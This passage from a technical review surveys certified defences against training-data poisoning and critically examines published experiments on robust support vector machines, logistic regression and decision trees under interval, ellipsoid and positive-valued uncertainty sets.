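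The programme represents the data by kernel values for pairs of points and uses bounds on each value. For a linear kernel, changing one point by up to δ per feature changes its product with an exact point x by at most δ times the ℓ1 norm of x. This is the allowance formula with x in place of w. Bounding the values separately makes the certificates somewhat loose, because moving one point changes all its kernel values together. Gosch and colleagues found the certificates tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

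They applied the method to very wide neural networks, which behave like support vector machines with a particular kernel. On a network of scientific papers with ten labelled papers per class, they certified some predictions even when the poisoner could alter every labelled paper. Models that used the links between papers had higher certified accuracy than one that ignored them. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Gosch, Chen and colleagues that certifies such models against wrong labels and altered links.

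Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the poisoning, all the training steps and the test predictions into one programme. Solving it gives the most harmful attack and an exact guarantee, for one fixed starting point and one order of the training data. Their experiments used linear models. With 100 training points from two half circles and an hour of computing, they could prove an attack optimal only for up to five wrong labels. With more wrong labels, the solver still gave a valid bound. Earlier methods based on bounding the weights certified 0% of test points in all of these experiments.

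A faster exact method for handling wrong labels may not exist. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding how many training labels a poisoner must change to alter the prediction for one chosen point is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. They computed upper and lower bounds on this number instead.

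## How well do these classifiers perform in experiments?

In published tests, robust classifiers usually make fewer errors than classifiers trained with neither robustness nor regularisation, and they do about as well as regularised classifiers. Only one of the experiments below took its half-widths from repeated measurements, so most of them test the robust loss but provide little evidence of how well it works with real intervals.

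### Gene expression in rats

El Ghaoui and Natsoulis used the rat data, with the standard deviations of three measurements as the half-widths of the intervals. They trained classifiers for three tasks, which were to separate 36 fibrates, 31 statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) or 54 azoles (a family that includes many antifungal drugs) from the rest of the 194 compounds. They trained on 60% of the compounds, tested on the other 40%, and averaged the results over ten repetitions and the three tasks. A classifier that never chose the class of interest would have an average error rate of about 21%.

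For the logistic loss, they compared the exact robust problem, its weighted ℓ1 bound, and an ordinary ℓ1 penalty that treats all genes alike. At ρ = 10⁻⁶ the results were:

| Logistic method | Test error | Genes used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact robust problem | 4.1% | 61 |
| Weighted ℓ1 bound | 4.7% | 40 |
| Unweighted ℓ1 penalty | 5.1% | 46 |

A test set has about 78 compounds, so the three methods misclassify 3.2, 3.7 and 4.0 of them on average. The exact method misclassifies half a compound fewer per test set than the method based on its bound. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis give no standard errors for these figures. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 4.1% from one of 4.7% would take about 18,000 independent test compounds per method, or fewer if both methods classify the same ones. The experiment made about 2,300 test predictions per method, all on the same 194 compounds.

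At this ρ the boxes are almost points, so the differences probably come from how each method chooses among the many classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. Even a very weak ℓ1 penalty favours classifiers with a small norm, but the exact robust problem does not once the boxes can be separated. Its solution then depends on where the solver stops, so the 4.1% may be due as much to the solver as to the robust loss.

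The two ℓ1 penalties differ only in the half-widths, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the weighting. Weighting by half-widths lowered the error by 0.4 percentage points and used six fewer genes. At some larger values of ρ, the unweighted penalty needed up to four times as many genes for a similar error rate. The hinge loss gave similar results, and El Ghaoui and Natsoulis considered its weighted bound the best compromise between accuracy, number of genes and computing time.

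The error rates may be too low for new drugs. Fewer than a dozen statins have reached the market, so the 31 statins are probably a few drugs at different doses and treatment times. The laboratory gave each drug at a low and a high dose and examined the animals at several times between six hours and seven days. If the training set and the test set contain different treatments with the same drug, the test is easier than classifying an unfamiliar drug.

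On a single split of the data, the weighted bound gave a fibrate classifier with 20 genes for the hinge loss and one with eight genes for the logistic loss. Each made two errors on the held-out compounds, but they shared only three genes. One of these shared genes, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down fats, has the largest weight in the hinge-loss classifier but only the fifth largest in the logistic-loss classifier. Each classifier also gives a negative weight to a different gene involved in making cholesterol.

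Two errors in 78 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%, so the equal scores do not prove that the classifiers are equally good. The gene lists probably overlap so little because fibrates change the activity of many genes together, and a sparse classifier needs only a few of them. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis also found that changing ρ often produced classifiers with comparable test errors and no genes in common. A short list is convenient for a diagnostic test, but the genes missing from it may respond to the drug just as strongly.

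### Seventy-five public data sets

Bertsimas and colleagues ran a much broader test on 75 data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. The data sets had up to 245,057 records and up to 857 features. In each one, the classifiers had to separate the first class from all the others. The researchers used 60% of the records for training, 20% for choosing ρ and the number of wrong labels to guard against, and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits.

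These data sets don't include measured errors, so every feature of every record had the same half-width ρ. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether it helps to treat imprecise measurements differently from precise ones.

Across 75 data sets, protecting both features and labels raised the support vector machine's test accuracy on 39, lowered it on 20 and left it unchanged on 16, compared with no protection. The corresponding counts were 40, 20 and 15 for logistic regression, and 33, 24 and 18 for decision trees. On average, accuracy rose by about 1.4 percentage points for each of the two linear methods and did not rise for trees.

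The larger gains that Bertsimas and colleagues emphasise, of 5.3, 4.0 and 1.3 points, apply only to data sets that satisfy

log₁₀ p ≥ 0.05a − 2.5,

where p is the number of features and a is the training accuracy of the unprotected classifier in per cent. With 10 features, the rule recommends robust training if a is at most 70%, and with 100 features if it is at most 90%. From about 316 features upwards, it always recommends robust training, so the rat data would satisfy it whatever the accuracy.

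| Unprotected method | Data sets that satisfy the rule | Average gain there (points) | Average gain elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 21 | 5.3 ± 1.9 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 4.0 ± 1.0 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 14 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | −0.3 ± 0.5 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The rule is plausible, since overfitting is worse with many features and a plain classifier that already does well has little room to improve. But Bertsimas and colleagues chose the rule's two coefficients by hand, from plots of the results on these same data sets, so the gains are likely to be smaller on new data.

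The hill-valley data set accounts for a third of the support vector machine's gain from robust training. The plain machine classified 58.8% of the test points correctly and the robust one 96.2%. Excluding this data set lowers the average gain from 5.3 points to 3.7 over the remaining 20. Plain logistic regression scored 99.3% on the same data, so a linear classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly. Yet the plain support vector machine classified fewer than 60% of its own training points correctly, so its hinge loss was almost certainly far from the minimum. Robust training seems to have fixed a numerical problem here rather than a problem with noisy data.

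Several other large gains come from very small data sets. On spect-heart, which has 80 records, the robust support vector machine scored 12.5 points higher than the plain one. Each test set has 16 records, so the gain is ten more correct predictions across the five splits.

Small data sets also make it difficult to choose the amount of protection. For the support vector machine, protecting features alone raised the average accuracy over the 75 data sets by 2.0 points, while protecting both features and labels raised it by 1.4. With reliable validation, protecting both should rarely do worse, because that method includes every feature-only classifier among its candidates. On a data set of 120 records about acute inflammations, where each validation set had only 24 records, the plain and feature-protected machines made no errors, but the one with both protections scored 90.8%.

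Protecting features added little to the support vector machine's training time. On a data set with 12,960 records, the time rose from 0.05 to 0.36 seconds. Protecting labels raised it to 59 seconds, because this version uses the binary variables that the linear programme given earlier avoids. The increase was less predictable for logistic regression. On a data set with 856 features, protecting them raised the training time from 0.4 to 113 seconds.

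### Comparison with regularised classifiers

The plain classifiers had no penalty on their weights, so these gains could come from regularisation alone. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore compared their methods with ℓ1-regularised ones, but they report the results inconsistently. For data sets that satisfy the rule, their introduction reports gains of 2.1 points for the support vector machine and 1.2 points for logistic regression. Their detailed results give 0.5 ± 1.1 and 1.9 ± 1.6, and neither gain is as large as two standard errors. For the support vector machine, the accuracies on the individual data sets agree with the 0.5-point gain.

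On the remaining data sets, the robust support vector machine was 0.7 points less accurate than the regularised one, and robust logistic regression was 0.1 points more accurate than its regularised version. Over all 75 data sets, the robust support vector machine won on 26 and lost on 35, while robust logistic regression won on 32 and lost on 33.

These comparisons include label protection. The support vector machine with feature protection alone, which is interval training with equal half-widths, was on average 0.2 ± 0.4 points more accurate than the ℓ1-regularised one. This small difference is unsurprising because the two methods are closely related when all half-widths are equal. On a data set about national flags, the plain machine scored 69.2%, the feature-protected one 87.7% and the regularised one 88.7%, so limiting the weights in almost any way would probably have helped.

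The robust classifiers compare slightly better on the earlier artificial data with two clusters and ten outliers. The ℓ1-regularised support vector machine had an average test error of 2.64%, higher than that of any robust version. The differences were larger in the worst tenth of the 2,000 data sets, where the error was at least 3.94% with the ℓ1 penalty, 3.65% with feature protection and 3.33% with both. For logistic regression, the ℓ1 penalty and feature protection gave nearly the same average error.

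Tuning may explain part of the gap for the support vector machine. Bertsimas and colleagues chose all parameters on 15 validation points, so a single error changed the validation score by almost 7 percentage points, and some of those points were outliers with random labels. The regularised support vector machine even did slightly worse than the plain one. With such noisy validation, a method can look better just because a poor parameter choice harms it less.

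### Decision trees

For trees, the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of robustness from that of better optimisation, because the baseline, CART, is a standard heuristic, whereas the robust trees come from a solver that optimises all the splits together. When Bertsimas and colleagues compared robust trees with unprotected trees from the same solver, the robust ones did better on 24 data sets and worse on 28. They scored 1.4 ± 0.8 points higher where the rule held and 0.7 ± 0.4 points lower elsewhere, which averages to about 0.3 points lower over all 75 data sets.

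The way the model treats wrong labels may be one reason. The model guards against Γ wrong labels in every leaf at once, although Γ is meant to be the limit for the whole tree. As a result, the majority class in each leaf must outnumber the minority by at least 2Γ. If Γ is 10% of the training points, every leaf must contain at least 20% of them, and no tree can have more than five leaves. In a timing test with this value of Γ and a small amount of feature protection, one of six data sets had no permitted tree.

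Computing time was also an obstacle. Even with feature protection alone, the solver could not prove its tree optimal within an hour on three of the six data sets. But it often found a good tree almost immediately, and running longer didn't always improve it.

### Boxes against ellipsoids

Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2022), in *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine*, compared different shapes of uncertainty set on ten of the UCI data sets. They started from a support vector machine with an ℓ1 penalty, whose constant b is then chosen to make the fewest training errors. The comparison therefore measures what an uncertainty set adds to ordinary regularisation.

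For each feature, the experiments set the half-width for every point in a class to ρ times the feature's standard deviation within that class, with ρ equal to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. These half-widths reflect how much patients or other cases differ from one another rather than measurement error. The ellipsoids used the same standard deviations, so the allowance became ρ√(σ₁²w₁² + … + σₙ²wₙ²) instead of ρσᵀ|w|.

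In the main test, Faccini and colleagues trained on 75% of the records and averaged over 100 random splits. With the best ρ for each shape, the ellipsoid had a lower test error than the box on all ten data sets, though often by a tiny margin. For example, the error on one breast cancer data set was 3.89% with the ellipsoid, 3.90% with the box and 4.89% with neither. The averages over the ten data sets show how much the comparison depends on ρ:

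| ρ | Average error, box | Average error, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no uncertainty set) | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 9.3% |

The ellipsoid worked better than the box over the range of ρ tested, but that range favors the ellipsoid. At the same ρ, the ellipsoid lies inside the box, so the box protects against more possible data values. When 30 features contribute equally, the box's allowance for uncertainty is more than five times as large. On five of the ten data sets, the box did best at ρ = 0.1, the smallest value tried, so a smaller box might have done better still.

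The widest boxes also produced the collapse described earlier. On a data set about climate simulation crashes, the error rose from 4.99% without a box to 8.50% at ρ = 0.3. The smaller class makes up 8.52% of the data, so the classifier must have assigned almost every case to the larger class.

A classifier that ignores the features can also appear to perform well. On a data set about ozone levels, the support vector machine without an uncertainty set had an error of 6.19%. The best robust model, which adds limits on the average deviation in certain directions to the box, reduced this to 3.06%. Faccini and colleagues count this as an improvement of 51%, the second largest in the main test. But the smaller class makes up only 3.08% of the records, so never predicting it would give about the same error. On the same data, the robust and regularised support vector machines of Bertsimas and colleagues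 both had an accuracy of 97.0%, probably for the same reason.

Boxes did better when training data were scarce. They gave the lowest error on three of the ten data sets with 25% of the records for training, on one with 50% and on none with 75%. Two of the three results at 25% were real improvements, with error falling from 4.8% to 3.7% on a breast cancer data set and from 7.6% to 6.4% on the climate simulations. The third data set, on heart rhythms, had 17 training records and 279 features, and the box's error of 29.0% was no better than always choosing the larger class.

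The largest relative improvement, 77%, came from a data set on skin diseases. With 25% of the records used for training, an ellipsoid reduced the error from about 2.0% to 0.46%, or from roughly five errors to one in a test set of 269 patients. With 75%, the improvement was also 77%, but the test set had only about 90 patients, and the average number of errors fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

Faccini and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in 29 of 30 comparisons. But in each one they compared the baseline with whichever of twelve robust variants had the lowest test error, which favours the robust methods. The 100 splits also reuse the same records, while a standard paired t-test treats the splits as independent. The small improvements are therefore less certain than the p-values suggest.

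The box and ellipsoid models took about a second to train. The models with limits on average deviations took up to 19 minutes, which is hard to justify when the ellipsoid models were almost as accurate on most of the data sets.

### Measurements that cannot be negative

Concentrations and many other measurements are always positive, but a wide box around a small value also includes negative ones. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, propose a set that avoids this. For a single feature, it contains all values z times the recorded one that satisfy

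z − ln z − 1 ≤ τ.

At τ = 0.1, the true value can be about 0.62 to 1.52 times the recorded value. As τ grows, the lower end approaches zero but never reaches it. With several features, τ limits their combined deviation, so they cannot all take their most extreme values at once.

Tanaka and colleagues tested the uncertainty set on 100 wines, half for training and half for testing. They removed the usual penalty from the support vector machine and relied on the set alone. As τ grew, the training objective and test accuracy changed much as they do in an ordinary support vector machine when regularisation becomes stronger. This agrees with the near tie between feature protection and the ℓ1 penalty on the 75 data sets. The test was small, with each of the 50 test wines counting for 2 percentage points of accuracy, and it involved no measured errors. They also did not compare the set with a box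 around the logarithm of each value, which would keep the values positive too.

### What kind of noise the tests contained

| Experiment | Source of the half-widths | Choice of scale | Errors beyond the assumed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Ghaoui and Natsoulis | Three measurements per compound | Results for a range of values | None added |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | Equal for all features and points | Validation | Random outliers in the artificial data only |
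| Faccini and colleagues | Spread of each feature within a class | Best of three values on the test data | None added |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Relative to each recorded value | Results for a range of values | None added |

One of the four experiments used measured half-widths, and one chose ρ without looking at the test results. None changed real data by known amounts, either within the boxes or beyond them. They therefore provide no direct evidence of how quickly accuracy falls as errors outgrow the intervals, although the theory predicts that this rate differs greatly between classifiers.

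Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that accuracy on unseen test data can replace such a check, because moving from training to test data is a kind of perturbation. But a test record differs from the training records mainly because it describes another patient or compound, and would differ even if every instrument were perfect. A robust classifier can score higher on test data just by overfitting less.
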